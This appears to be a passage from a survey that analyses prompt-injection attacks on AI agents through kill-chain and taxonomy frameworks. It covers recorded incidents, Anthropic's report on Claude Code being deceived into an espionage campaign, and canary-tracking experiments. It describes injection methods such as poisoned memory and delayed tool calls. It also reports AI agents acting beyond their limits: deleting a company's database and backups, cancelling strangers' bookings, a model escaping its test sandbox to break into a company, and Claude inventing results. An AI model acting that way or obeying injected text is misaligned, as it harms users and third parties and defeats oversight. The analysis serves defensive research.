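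Reconnaissance by the model differs from the attacker's research in NVIDIA's example, though one attack could include both. The two also call for different defences. NVIDIA recommends limiting who can use the system, removing details from error messages and watching for people who probe it. These measures hinder an outsider, but they do little once the model has taken in the attacker's text and can look through its own tools. Brodt and colleagues reviewed about twenty kinds of countermeasure and found none aimed at reconnaissance by the model. A kill chain can reveal gaps like this one, which would appear as an empty cell in Lockheed Martin's table of defences.

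The difference also affects what a test should include. An evaluator who already has the agent can skip target selection, as PETIoT did. Reconnaissance by the model is still relevant, because it takes place during the test and may show up in the agent's tool calls.

### Privilege as willingness

On an ordinary computer, privilege belongs to an account. An administrator can change settings that other users cannot, and an intruder escalates privilege by gaining the administrator's rights. Brodt and colleagues redefine privilege as a model's willingness to use abilities that its training or its developer's instructions restrict. The accountant's assistant already had the login and tools it needed to send the tax records, and a successful jailbreak only stops it from refusing to send them.

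The redefinition works for requests that a model would normally refuse, but many harmful requests look harmless. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) divides the idea into alignment bypass, which overcomes a refusal, and capability abuse, which gets an agent to use its existing permissions for the attacker's benefit when there is no refusal to overcome. An injected request to forward a document may need only capability abuse, since forwarding documents is part of an office assistant's job.

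The two definitions give different results for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, that let an outsider obtain private data by sending an email. McHugh classes it mainly as capability abuse, because Copilot already had access to the data. Brodt and colleagues count privilege escalation among its stages, because Copilot automatically mixes retrieved content into its context. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, because the mixing involves no refusal. If privilege escalation did not occur, the attack passed through one stage fewer than they count.

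### Poisoned memory in place of a backdoor

For an agent, the equivalent of an installed backdoor is usually text. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways it can survive. Retrieval-independent persistence puts the attacker's instructions in the agent's long-term memory, which the application adds to every later conversation. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the instructions sit in an email, calendar or document store and take effect only when the agent retrieves them. Instructions in memory are more dangerous because the attacker doesn't have to wait for a relevant question.

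Any malicious email that stays in a mailbox counts as retrieval-dependent persistence, so the attacker achieves it just by sending the email. Installing a backdoor on a computer, by contrast, required the attacker's code to run first. Two agents could therefore receive the same persistence score for very different failures. One may have saved the attacker's instructions to its own memory, while the other only had access to an inbox that still contained the email.

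It also puts the stages out of order. In NVIDIA's example, the poisoned comment is already in the database before the hijack, even though persist comes after hijack in the list. *Agents of Chaos*, a November 2026 survey of attacks on agents, addresses this more directly by separating the insertion of malicious content from its activation. An attacker may insert text one day, and the agent may act on it much later in another part of the system. A test that ends when the first task finishes could miss the activation.

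The survey's lifecycle has six stages: insertion; the agent's exposure to the inserted content; interpretation; action; persistence and spread; and detection, containment and recovery. The defender carries out the last stage, as with PETIoT's fixing stage. Recovery is a problem for an agent with memory because closing the route by which the instructions arrived does not remove the copy the agent has saved.

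### An authorised action at the end

A hijacked agent can do damage through tools its user has authorised, such as an email account. NVIDIA points out that a model often cannot cause harm by itself, and that the harm comes from what other software does with its output. Brodt and colleagues argue that an application's permissions limit how severe the harm can be. An assistant that can only summarise text can mislead its user, while one with a payment tool can also lose the user's money.

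*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) specifies software that checks an agent's actions before they happen. It divides an attack into injection, hijacking, execution and impact, and places the check between hijacking and execution. Hijacking happens inside the model, where the specification treats it as unobservable, and the impact happens in outside systems that the software does not control. The specification therefore calls the moment before a tool call the only reliable place to intervene.

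"Only" is too strong if the earlier defences that NVIDIA proposes work even some of the time. The check is also difficult, because the accountant's assistant uses the same tool and the same account whether it emails a tax return to a client or to the thief. The address differs, but a legitimate client may also write from a new address. The software or the evaluator has to compare the tool call with what the user asked for to tell the two apart.

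Agents that can run programs are an exception to this pattern, because an attacker who gets one to run hostile code can continue with a conventional intrusion. Brodt and colleagues note that this may begin a new kill chain. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), which studies attacks on AI hacking agents, treats its whole chain as part of the exploitation stage in the older model.

### Describing the injection by its parts

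McHugh's component model, published in August 2026, divides a prompt injection into parts, whereas a kill chain divides an attack into stages over time. McHugh works at Preamble, a company that reported an early form of prompt injection in 2022. McHugh argues that experts can name the parts of a conventional software exploit, but analysts usually record a prompt injection as a string of text. Two injections with completely different wording may then look unrelated even if they make an agent do the same thing.

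The framework has seven parts. The carrier is the innocent-looking content around the attacker's instructions, and the delivery vector is the route by which they reach the AI model. Concealment hides them from people or filters. The context-break makes the model treat what follows as new instructions instead of information. Privilege escalation covers alignment bypass and capability abuse, and the payload is what the attacker wants done. The return channel carries the results back. Some parts may be missing, since an attacker who only wants to destroy data, for example, needs no return channel.

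McHugh's mapping of these parts onto the promptware stages is many-to-many. Initial access involves the delivery vector and often the carrier and concealment. The payload appears in five of the seven stages: reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and actions on objective. A single sentence of injected text can therefore belong to several stages.

The mapping omits the context-break, the part meant to make the model start obeying the attacker. This suggests a gap in the promptware chain. Initial access ends when the text enters the context, even if the model then ignores it, and the next stage is jailbreaking, which an ordinary-looking request does not need. Brodt and colleagues do count telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions as an early form of jailbreaking, but McHugh usually labels the same wording a context-break with a fragment of payload. An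 evaluator who follows the promptware chain closely could therefore have no clear place to record whether the model followed the injected instructions, which is the most basic result.

Other chains do include a stage for the point where the model starts to obey the attacker's text. NVIDIA calls it hijack, and *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) calls it context manipulation. The OpenClaw analysis, which concerns a personal agent that runs on a user's computer, takes its other five stages directly from MITRE ATT&CK's tactics and argues that this one has no equivalent there. The argument for a new stage is fair, since the attacker exploits the model's interpretation of text instead of a flaw in a program. The five borrowed stages also suggest that most of the existing vocabulary still applies once the model has started to obey.

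McHugh's model is more useful than a kill chain for designing variations of a test. For example, an evaluator can keep the attacker's goal fixed and change only the carrier to see whether the result changes. The model also records goals in order, such as finding out which tools exist and then reading files, so it keeps some of a kill chain's sequence. But McHugh offers no evidence yet that analysts would apply the labels consistently, and expects them to disagree about where one goal ends and the next begins. McHugh presents the kill chain as an "operational view" of the same attacks, which makes the two models complementary.

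### Describing the injection by how it persuades

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, October 2026) presents a narrower scheme, the PIAtlas taxonomy, which classifies an injection only by how the attacker constructs the text to overcome the model. Its six classes are based on what the attacker alters: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how readable it is to filters, the reason given for complying, the situation described to the model, or the form of the response. One injection can belong to several classes.

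PIAtlas deliberately leaves out how the text arrives, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording. Its comparison with the promptware chain treats reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, and lateral movement as matters of "lifecycle" outside the taxonomy, so four of the chain's seven stages have no counterpart in PIAtlas. This does not show that the stages are wrong, because the two schemes describe different things, but neither can be used to check the other's account of an attack from start to finish.

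PIAtlas more seriously challenges the idea that a test is thorough if it covers every stage. Damianakis and Psounis classified 4,663 attack templates from curated public datasets and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and adapted to its defences. Competitors disguised the source of their text in 76 per cent of their templates (compared with 35 per cent in the curated data), used obfuscation in 69 per cent (compared with 5 per cent) and used social engineering in 67 per cent (compared with 29 per cent). Several benchmarks commonly used to test agents' defences covered only two to four of the six classes.

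An agent could therefore pass a test that included all seven promptware stages and still fail against a type of wording that the test never tried. The evidence for the size of the gap comes from only one competition, and an AI model assigned the labels, although one author checked a sample of 300 and agreed with most of them. Whatever the exact percentages, if every injection in a test uses similar wording, adding later stages doesn't show how the agent would respond to different wording at the start.

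In the same study, Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly reported incidents and found that none needed more than three of their classes. In many of them, the decisive factor was how the text arrived or how the application displayed it, rather than its wording. PIAtlas excludes both factors, but a kill chain can record them.

### Whether optional stages still make a chain

Brodt and colleagues offer their chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy", which is a reply to most of these objections. It is meant to make defenders look beyond the injection to what can happen afterwards. They do not claim that it captures every attack or that its stages always have sharp boundaries. Attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time.

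The reply is convincing for that purpose. A developer who assumes that some injections will succeed can still ask whether the agent should be able to write to its own memory, open outside web pages or email people it has never contacted. Brodt and colleagues suggest using the stages to judge exposure. They rate an application that allows all seven stages as a higher risk than one with no means of persistence, no route to other systems and no high-impact tools.

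But making the stages optional gives up a central feature of the 2011 model, in which blocking any one stage stopped the attack. If an agent emails the tax records the first time it reads the thief's form, blocking command and control only prevents the thief from sending new orders later. A defence at an optional stage limits the damage, but it stops an attack only if the attack depends on that stage.

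The number of stages in an attack doesn't reliably measure its severity. An attacker who steals every client's records in one session uses fewer stages, but does more harm, than one who installs a lasting instruction to add a joke to outgoing emails. The count may indicate how elaborate an attack is, but a score for harm must also account for what the agent did and what it had permission to do.

### Harm without an attacker

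Every kill chain follows an attacker's progress, but some of the harm that agents cause involves no attacker. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, September 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company and, in trying to fix it, deleted the company's database and all its backups. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Schneier, who also co-wrote the promptware papers, has documented harm both with and without an attacker.

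The agent deleted the database while working on a task from its user. Nobody had planted instructions or tried to gain access, and the deletion was a bad solution to an ordinary problem. Sorting the agent's actions into kill chain stages would make the deletion look like the last stage of an attack, and any earlier exploration of the system could look like reconnaissance. An investigator would then search for an entry point that didn't exist.

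In a third case from the same essay, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test in July 2026, and the model left its isolated test environment and broke into another company to steal the answers. A kill chain could describe the break-in, because the model was acting as an intruder, but it would not explain why the model attacked a company that nobody had asked it to attack.

The AARM specification recognises this limit in its own model. It says that "intent drift", in which an agent's reasoning gradually moves away from what the user wanted without any malicious content, follows a different lifecycle from an attack. A check before each tool call might still catch the resulting action, because deleting a database is just as visible when the agent does it by mistake. The check would have to compare the action with the user's request, which doesn't depend on finding an attacker.

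## What recorded incidents show about the stages

A kill chain lists the stages an attack could include, and records of past attacks show which of them occurred. For attacks on agents, Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 studies and incidents by stage in a table in the promptware paper. Records of attacks that used agents come from government agencies and from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Those accounts mostly divide attacks into different stages.

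### Thirty-six attacks on AI applications

The 36 cases run from February 2023 to January 2026. Adding up the marks that Brodt and colleagues gave each case produces these totals:

| Stage | 2023 (3 cases) | 2024 (12 cases) | 2025 to January 2026 (21 cases) | All 36 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | 2 | 11 | 20 | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
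| Persistence | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Command and control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |

Every case includes the first and last stages, which is unsurprising because few people publish attacks that failed to gain access or had no effect. The stages in between vary much more. No case has more than five stages, and none combines command and control with lateral movement.

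Brodt and colleagues write that at least 21 attacks crossed four or more stages in their abstract, but at least 15 in their introduction. Their table contains 22. The figure of 15 matches the number of cases from 2025 and January 2026, excluding the seven from 2024. They also give two figures for persistence in 2024, five and six, and the table supports five.

The recorded incidents only weakly support the paper's conclusion that attacks have steadily covered more of the chain. The average number of stages per case rose from 2.7 in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 in the last period, but most of that increase came between the first two periods, and the first has only three cases. The earliest five-stage attack dates from March 2024. Attacks of that length made up 25 per cent of cases in 2024 and only slightly more, 29 per cent, afterwards.

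The totals also depend on how broadly Brodt and colleagues define each stage. Nine of the 17 cases with persistence had the retrieval-dependent kind, which an attacker can achieve just by sending an email. If those nine were not counted as persistence, the number of cases with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17.

Privilege escalation is even less clear. For 12 of the 33 cases, the table describes it only as "control bypass", so readers can't tell whether the model had anything to refuse. The entry for GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, has the same problem as the EchoLeak entry, because it mentions only the automatic retrieval of documents.

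One of the two cases of command and control, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot called Reprompt, lacked the persistence that the chain requires for this stage. Copilot repeatedly fetched new instructions from the attacker's server, but the attacker's control ended with the session. This suggests that an attacker can direct an agent without persistence, so an evaluator can't rule out command and control just because an agent retains nothing between tasks.

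The count of two also leaves out attackers who gained control by conventional means. In separate demonstrations against Claude's computer-use agent and the coding agent Devin, injected text got the agent to run malware, which gave the attacker a control channel and lasting access to the machine. Brodt and colleagues count only three stages in each of these attacks and four in one that leaked messages from private Slack channels, even though the shorter attacks gave the attacker more power.

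### From a calendar invitation to a smart home

One of the five-stage attacks reached smart-home devices such as windows, lights and heating. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated it against Google's assistant in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025). The Zoom example in the previous section is another version of the attack from the same paper.

As in the Zoom version, the attacker gains initial access through the title of a calendar invitation. Some applications settle on a plan before they read untrusted text, so that the text cannot cause them to use new tools. The attack gets around this by delaying the action until later in the conversation. Brodt and colleagues list this delay as the privilege escalation, but in an appendix on the Zoom version they say the escalation comes from persuading the assistant to adopt a new role.

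The invitation again counts as persistence, although the assistant may never read it a second time. There is no reconnaissance or command and control. The last two stages are hard to separate because one tool call could both move from the calendar to the home controls (lateral movement) and open a window (the action on the objective).

This attack reaches home devices without any of the access that the PETIoT testers had. The attacker doesn't need to be on the home network or find a flaw in the window or the lights, because the user has already let the assistant control them. A tester could check every device in the house and find no flaws, and the house would still be open to this attack.

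*Invitation Is All You Need!* also rates the attacks by likelihood and risk. The ratings reflect the expertise and preparation time an attacker needs and what the user has to do, none of which a count of stages records. Nearly all the attacks were rated "very likely", but their risk ranged from low to critical. The suggested safeguards include a countdown with a cancel button before the assistant acts and a notice afterwards. Both apply at the end of the chain, so they could help however the attacker got in.

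In a demonstration from October 2023, a picture containing hidden text changed how GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, answered a question. Brodt and colleagues count only two stages, initial access and an action on the objective. They mark no privilege escalation, which makes sense if the model had no reason to refuse. The attack did not persist or spread.

Much of the difference between the two cases comes from what the applications could do. In the GPT-4V demonstration, the attacker could only influence an answer, whereas Google's assistant had access to a calendar, a phone and a home. Comparing the cases by number of stages would mostly measure this difference and show little about how readily each model obeyed an attacker.

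### Why the counts are not rates

Most of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers, who chose the targets and could stop once they had proved their point. Brodt and colleagues call the cases prominent but don't explain how they chose them or report that anyone else checked the coding.

Much of the record also comes from a few people. The security researcher Johann Rehberger produced 12 of the 36 cases. Nassi, who co-wrote the promptware paper, also co-wrote three of the studies in its table. All three have five stages, and one is the only case with reconnaissance. The best examples of the chain therefore come partly from someone who helped design it, although this doesn't mean the coding is wrong.

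The table also leaves out failed attacks. It includes the case of Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. Someone persuaded Freysa to hand over about $47,000, partly by posing as an administrator. This was attempt number 482, according to the paper's reference for the case. The table lists only the successful attempt, so a reader who treated its 36 rows as a sample of attempts would wrongly conclude that every attack succeeds.

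Changes over time are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Brodt and colleagues note that AI applications gained more permissions during these years. The recorded incidents from 2023 may therefore lack persistence and lateral movement because early chatbots gave attackers few ways to try them.

The recorded incidents show that most of the stages are possible, often against real products, but not how often attackers attempt each stage or how difficult it is. Reconnaissance by the model may be rare in these incidents because attackers don't need it, or because researchers who already know their target have little reason to demonstrate it. Someone attacking an unfamiliar application might rely on it more.

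### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a detailed early account of agents used as attackers. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic considers the group Chinese and state-sponsored, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group had built software that divided the work into small tasks for several copies of Claude and kept track of the results.

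Anthropic describes the operation in six phases:

| Phase | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting the campaign and choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive security tests |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once, with little guidance | Gave overall direction |
| 3. Finding and testing flaws | Found flaws, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the move to active exploitation |
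| 4. Collecting credentials and lateral movement | Collected login details and worked out which systems they opened | Reviewed the login details and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Documentation and handoff | Recorded the whole operation | Apparently gave other teams continuing access |

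Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work across the whole campaign, but gives no percentage for each phase. Anthropic bases the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which indicate how much work Claude did but not how much control it had. In an example from phase 3, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes deciding whether the attack should go ahead.

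The phases resemble Lockheed Martin's stages at the beginning and the end, but differ in the middle. Claude prepared attack code, which corresponds to weaponization, but the example involves a flaw in a target's systems rather than a file sent to an employee. Lateral movement and the collection of login details share a phase. Command and control has no phase of its own, although Claude used remote command tools throughout. In another example, Claude created a backdoor account halfway through extracting a database. In Lockheed Martin's 2011 model, that step would be installation, two stages before actions on objectives.

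Reconnaissance also happened more than once. Anthropic's description of phase 2 includes mapping a network the attackers had already entered, and its example for phase 3 ends with a search for more internal systems. The Royal Holloway report identified the same repeating cycle in attacks on cloud networks. A test that gave credit for reconnaissance only at the start would miss much of what the agent did.

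The attackers also had to deceive Claude before they could use it. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. An evaluator who presents each stage as a separate exercise may accidentally hide the attack in the same way. The agent might agree to every exercise but refuse if it saw the whole attack.

Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented results, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. An evaluator would have to do the same before giving an agent credit for a stage. Anthropic does not say how far the unsuccessful intrusions got, which would have helped show which stages were hardest.

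### Ordinary techniques in an unusual order

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, placed the campaign among 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. Most account owners wanted help with preparation, and 560 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement.

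These figures describe how people used one company's models, so they do not show how far each attack got. Someone who wrote malware with Claude may have carried out the later stages by hand or with another model. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which may have left out brief or well-hidden activity.

The most common tactic was defence evasion, or trying to avoid detection, which appeared in 84 per cent of the accounts. The 2011 kill chain has no stage for it, and Brodt and colleagues treat it as part of several stages. An evaluation that follows either chain could therefore overlook this tactic unless it scores evasion separately.

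The espionage campaign used 30 techniques across 13 of ATT&CK's tactics. Dozens of accounts that Anthropic considered medium risk used a similar range of techniques, but the campaign received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues argue that the difference was the attackers' use of an agent to link ordinary techniques and choose what to do next. ATT&CK had no entry for this. Anthropic produced the risk score itself, relying partly on its own classifiers and Claude's judgements, so the score isn't independent evidence. But the argument doesn't depend on the score, because a list of techniques cannot show who chose them or how one led to another.

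Even Anthropic's two accounts leave some doubt about who controlled the last stage. According to the 2025 report, Claude autonomously downloaded the results of a database search, and a human approved the final targets afterwards. Guru and colleagues write that a human using Claude's tools directed the final extraction of data. The accounts may both be accurate if they refer to different downloads. They also show that an evaluator has to decide whether to credit a stage to whoever ordered it or to whoever carried it out.

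### Attacks with agents in autumn 2026

Attacks of this kind became much more common the following year. In September 2026, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, in the post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September.

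The NCSC attributes the rise in AI-driven attacks to "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents through an attack. Developers originally made these frameworks for authorised security testing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency found the weaknesses and underlying tools were already known. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them, but they generated a lot of suspicious activity that defenders could detect.

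Martin reports that the agency's main concerns are speed, scale, cost and persistence, rather than any sequence of stages. "Persistence" here means that an agent keeps trying, not the kill chain stage of that name. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) comes closest to describing a stage when it reports that some attacks left a foothold for agents or people to use later, while others caused downtime.

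The FBI comes closer to describing a kill chain. Its alert of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), concerns ARTEX, the framework that the NCSC also considered most prominent. An ARTEX user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents carries it out with little further help. The FBI says ARTEX automates multiple phases "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration", but sorts the activity by MITRE ATT&CK instead of Lockheed Martin's seven stages.

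According to the alert, the attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. A compromise at one backup service also led to attempted logins at more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. As in the Target breach, the end of one attack was the beginning of many others, so an evaluator who counts stages has to decide whether each customer starts a new chain.

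These accounts are better evidence of what attackers do than a researcher's demonstration, but they aren't a representative sample either. An agency learns about attacks that someone noticed and reported, and it may recognise ARTEX partly because the tool's name can appear in network traffic and file names. Timing alone is weak evidence that ARTEX was involved in an incident. In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) notes that the alert coincided with a series of major outages in the United States, but that no evidence linked them to the tool.

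The FBI followed the alert with a broader warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). According to the warning, attacking agents typically make decisions faster, quickly change requests that have failed, and use login details as soon as they find them. These behaviours can appear at almost any stage, and they are easier to observe in a test than an attacker's intentions because the tester can see how an agent responds to a failure or a newly found password.

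According to the FBI, attackers are also avoiding conventional malware by taking over the accounts and access keys that software uses to connect to other software. An attacker who does this may not need to deliver a file or install a backdoor. Martin's September article describes something similar in laboratories' own security evaluations, where models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

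The agents also combine small mistakes in a system's settings until they gain administrator rights. The FBI therefore advises organisations to first fix the weaknesses that lead to important systems, instead of working down a list ordered by severity. PETIoT's testers scored each flaw in the camera separately, which is reasonable for one device, but an agent that moves through a network can combine several minor flaws into a serious one.

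Fast attacks also undermine the kill chain's original purpose of giving defenders several chances to stop an intruder. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) quotes the FBI as saying that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. A defender might detect every stage and still have no time to respond between them, which is why the FBI recommends automatic measures such as cancelling stolen credentials. A score that records only which stages an agent reached would be the same for a three-hour attack and a three-month one.

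## Experiments that follow an injected instruction stage by stage

Records of real attacks mostly leave out the ones that failed. An experiment can include them because the tester plants the malicious instruction and observes every run. Most experiments, however, record only the final outcome. Suppose the accountant's assistant reads the thief's form, but the tax records never reach the thief. The assistant may have ignored the instruction, saved it to memory for a later session, or sent the records to the wrong address. A test that checks only whether the thief got the records counts all three as the same failed attack.

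Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, criticises two benchmarks from 2024 for not breaking their results down by stage. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 injections, and reports how often the agent completes the user's task and how often the attack succeeds. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases and a single outcome measure. A survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), found that four of the five benchmarks it compared relied mainly on a yes-or-no check, such as whether the agent made a particular function call. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *METAPI*, call AgentDojo the most popular benchmark of its kind and criticise its small scale, but their own toolkit also judges an attack by its final outcome.

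WASP, a 2025 benchmark for agents that use websites, was an early exception. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains WASP's two rates: how often the attacker's text diverts the agent at any point, and how often the agent completes the attacker's task. The difference between them is the share of attacks that diverted the agent but then failed, though it doesn't show at which stage they failed.

### A marker followed through two agents

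Wang, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put a unique code called a canary in every injected instruction and logged each place where the code turned up. The log has four stages, an idea for which Wang cites Hutchins and colleagues:

1. Exposed: the code appears in a tool result that the agent receives.
2. Persisted: the agent includes the code in a note that it writes to shared memory.
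3. Relayed: a second agent reads the note.
4. Executed: the code appears in an outgoing tool call, such as a report emailed to the attacker.

The main test used two agents. The first opened a web page containing the attacker's instruction and wrote a summary to memory. The second read the summary and emailed a report. The instruction was to send an extra report to an outside address.

The whole study had 950 runs with five models. The attacker's text arrived through six channels: web pages, stored memory, tool results, visible text in PDFs, invisible text in PDFs, and audio. There were five defence conditions, consisting of no defence, three defences used separately, and all three together. These are the numbers of markers that reached each stage of the two-agent test without a defence:

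| Model | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the differences between the models appear when the first agent writes its note. Every marker reached the exposed stage because the task required the first agent to open the page. No marker disappeared at the relayed stage because the second agent's task was to read the note. Only the memory write and the final action tested what a model would do with the attacker's text.

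The log also shows that GPT-4o-mini typically sent the malicious report one step after reading the instruction. Some DeepSeek runs took up to 12 steps because the agent finished all the user's work first. Compromised agents often completed the legitimate task as well, so a tester who checked only that the right person received a report would have missed the malicious one.

### What the stages add to a 15 per cent success rate

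An ordinary benchmark would report a 15 per cent attack success rate for GPT-5-mini, because 3 of 20 attacks worked. Wang's log splits that figure into pass rates for three stages. Of the 20 markers, 3 survived the memory write (15 per cent), and the second agent read all 3 and acted on all 3 (100 per cent at each stage). Multiplying the three rates gives the overall 15 per cent.

A different system could reach the same 15 per cent if it copied all 20 markers into memory and the second agent acted on three of them. The two systems would need different repairs. With GPT-5-mini, all the protection that Wang observed came from the agent that took the notes, so replacing it with a model that copies injected instructions more often could remove that protection. In the other system, the acting agent would provide the protection, but the memory would still contain 20 malicious instructions that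 any other agent could read.

But three cases are too few to show much about the last stage. Wang gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 36 per cent for the memory write, and the same method gives 44 to 100 per cent for the 3 out of 3 at the last stage. If the second agent obeyed half of the instructions it read, it would still obey three in a row one time in eight. GPT-5-mini may therefore have some resistance at the last stage that the test was too small to detect. Since 15 per cent of markers survive the memory write, a tester would need about 200 runs to observe 30 cases past it.

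### Different results through different channels

The attack's success rate against DeepSeek depended on how the injected instruction reached the agent. The attack succeeded in all eight runs where the instruction came through a tool result, but in none of the 24 runs where the instruction was already in stored memory when the agent started. The stored-memory result held across three batches over 17 days. Testing only one of these channels would have made the model look either completely safe or completely unsafe.

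Wang suggests that DeepSeek trusts stored records less than live tool results, but acknowledges that tests from outside the model cannot confirm this. In the two-agent test, the second DeepSeek agent also read the instruction from memory, yet the attack succeeded all eight times, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. The wording of the notes or the design of the task may also have mattered.

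In a pilot test with PDFs, no attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded because the model never opened the PDF containing the attacker's text. Without a stage-by-stage record, this result could be mistaken for perfect resistance. Wang excluded those runs from further analysis.

### How far the canary results can be trusted

Wang mainly recommends putting a model that resists injections, such as Claude, wherever one agent writes notes for another. The 40 two-agent runs with Claude support this, with an upper confidence limit of 8 per cent on the share of markers that survive. In the abstract, Wang credits the memory write with stopping all 164 attacks on Claude, but the paper reports the marker's survival at that stage only for the 40 two-agent runs. In the stored-memory test, as Wang describes it, the agent reads a poisoned record and may act on it without writing to memory, so something other than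 the memory write must have stopped those attacks.

Wang also hypothesizes that Claude's protection works when the model writes to memory but not when it reads from it. In a pilot test, Claude Haiku read a note written by GPT-4o-mini and followed the injected instruction in two of three runs. However, Haiku followed none of the 20 instructions it read in the stored-memory test, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

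The results for defences are also hard to interpret. None of the four active defence set-ups stopped the attacks on GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek in the two-agent and tool-result tests. Wang argues that each defence monitored the wrong channel. For example, one filter scans what an agent writes to memory, so it cannot stop text stored before the session began. This explains a failure in the stored-memory test but not in the two-agent test, where an agent wrote the note. The same filter stopped all 12 attacks in the PDF pilot.

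Some of the paper's totals are inconsistent. It refers to 764 attacked runs, but 256 of those were controls with no injection, which leaves 508. The results by model cover 428 attacked runs without defences, while the results by channel add up to 412. Wang also reports checking all 22 successful text attacks by hand for scoring errors, but the results by channel contain 49 successes. A later version of *Kill-Chain Canaries* rewords the abstract but keeps its headline figures.

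The marker is an imperfect measure because it tracks a string of characters rather than the instruction's meaning. A model would count as compromised if it quoted the code in an outgoing message while refusing to obey, and a note would count as safe if it dropped the code but kept the instruction. In the PDF pilot, the second GPT-4o-mini agent read three notes containing the code from a visible instruction and acted on none of them. Wang tentatively suggests that the first agent had paraphrased the instruction until it no longer read like an order.

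The study's scope is narrow too. One researcher ran it with one type of task, and the PDF tests had only three runs per combination of conditions. The models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The injections were plain commands that Wang did not adapt to any model. Wang also set the models to give their most predictable answers, so 20 runs of the same test may provide less information than 20 varied ones. The results are better evidence that tracking stages is useful than that any particular model is safe.

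### Probes inside NVIDIA's research assistant

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera had already tested an application at several internal points in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025). The application, AI-Q, is an assistant that searches the web and a collection of documents and then writes a report. It always summarises its sources first, then refines the summary, then produces the final version.

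Ghosh and colleagues began with the same difficulty as Wang. If a tester plants a malicious document in AI-Q's database, the attack works only if the search finds the document, a ranking step selects it, and the model obeys it. If the report comes out clean, the tester can't tell which of these steps failed. Ghosh and colleagues therefore skipped the search and used an "injection probe" to insert the attacker's text directly into the search results. "Evaluation probes" then scored the output of each of the three writing steps from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success).

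The team tested 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each, ran every attack five times and recorded three scores per run, for a total of 6,930. For attacks in the search results, the average score fell from 0.38 after the first step to 0.17 in the final report. For attacks typed by the user, it rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. A likely reason is that each step edits the report to suit the user's request, which removes irrelevant text but preserves a harmful request from the user. The two groups of attacks had different goals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of where the attack entered.

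The second and third steps each appear to have removed about a third of the risk from search results, although Ghosh and colleagues report reductions of 68 and 65 per cent. Those reductions would have lowered the score from 0.38 to about 0.04, but the reported final score is 0.17. That score fits if the second step left 68 per cent of the risk and the third left 65 per cent of what remained, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is about 0.17.

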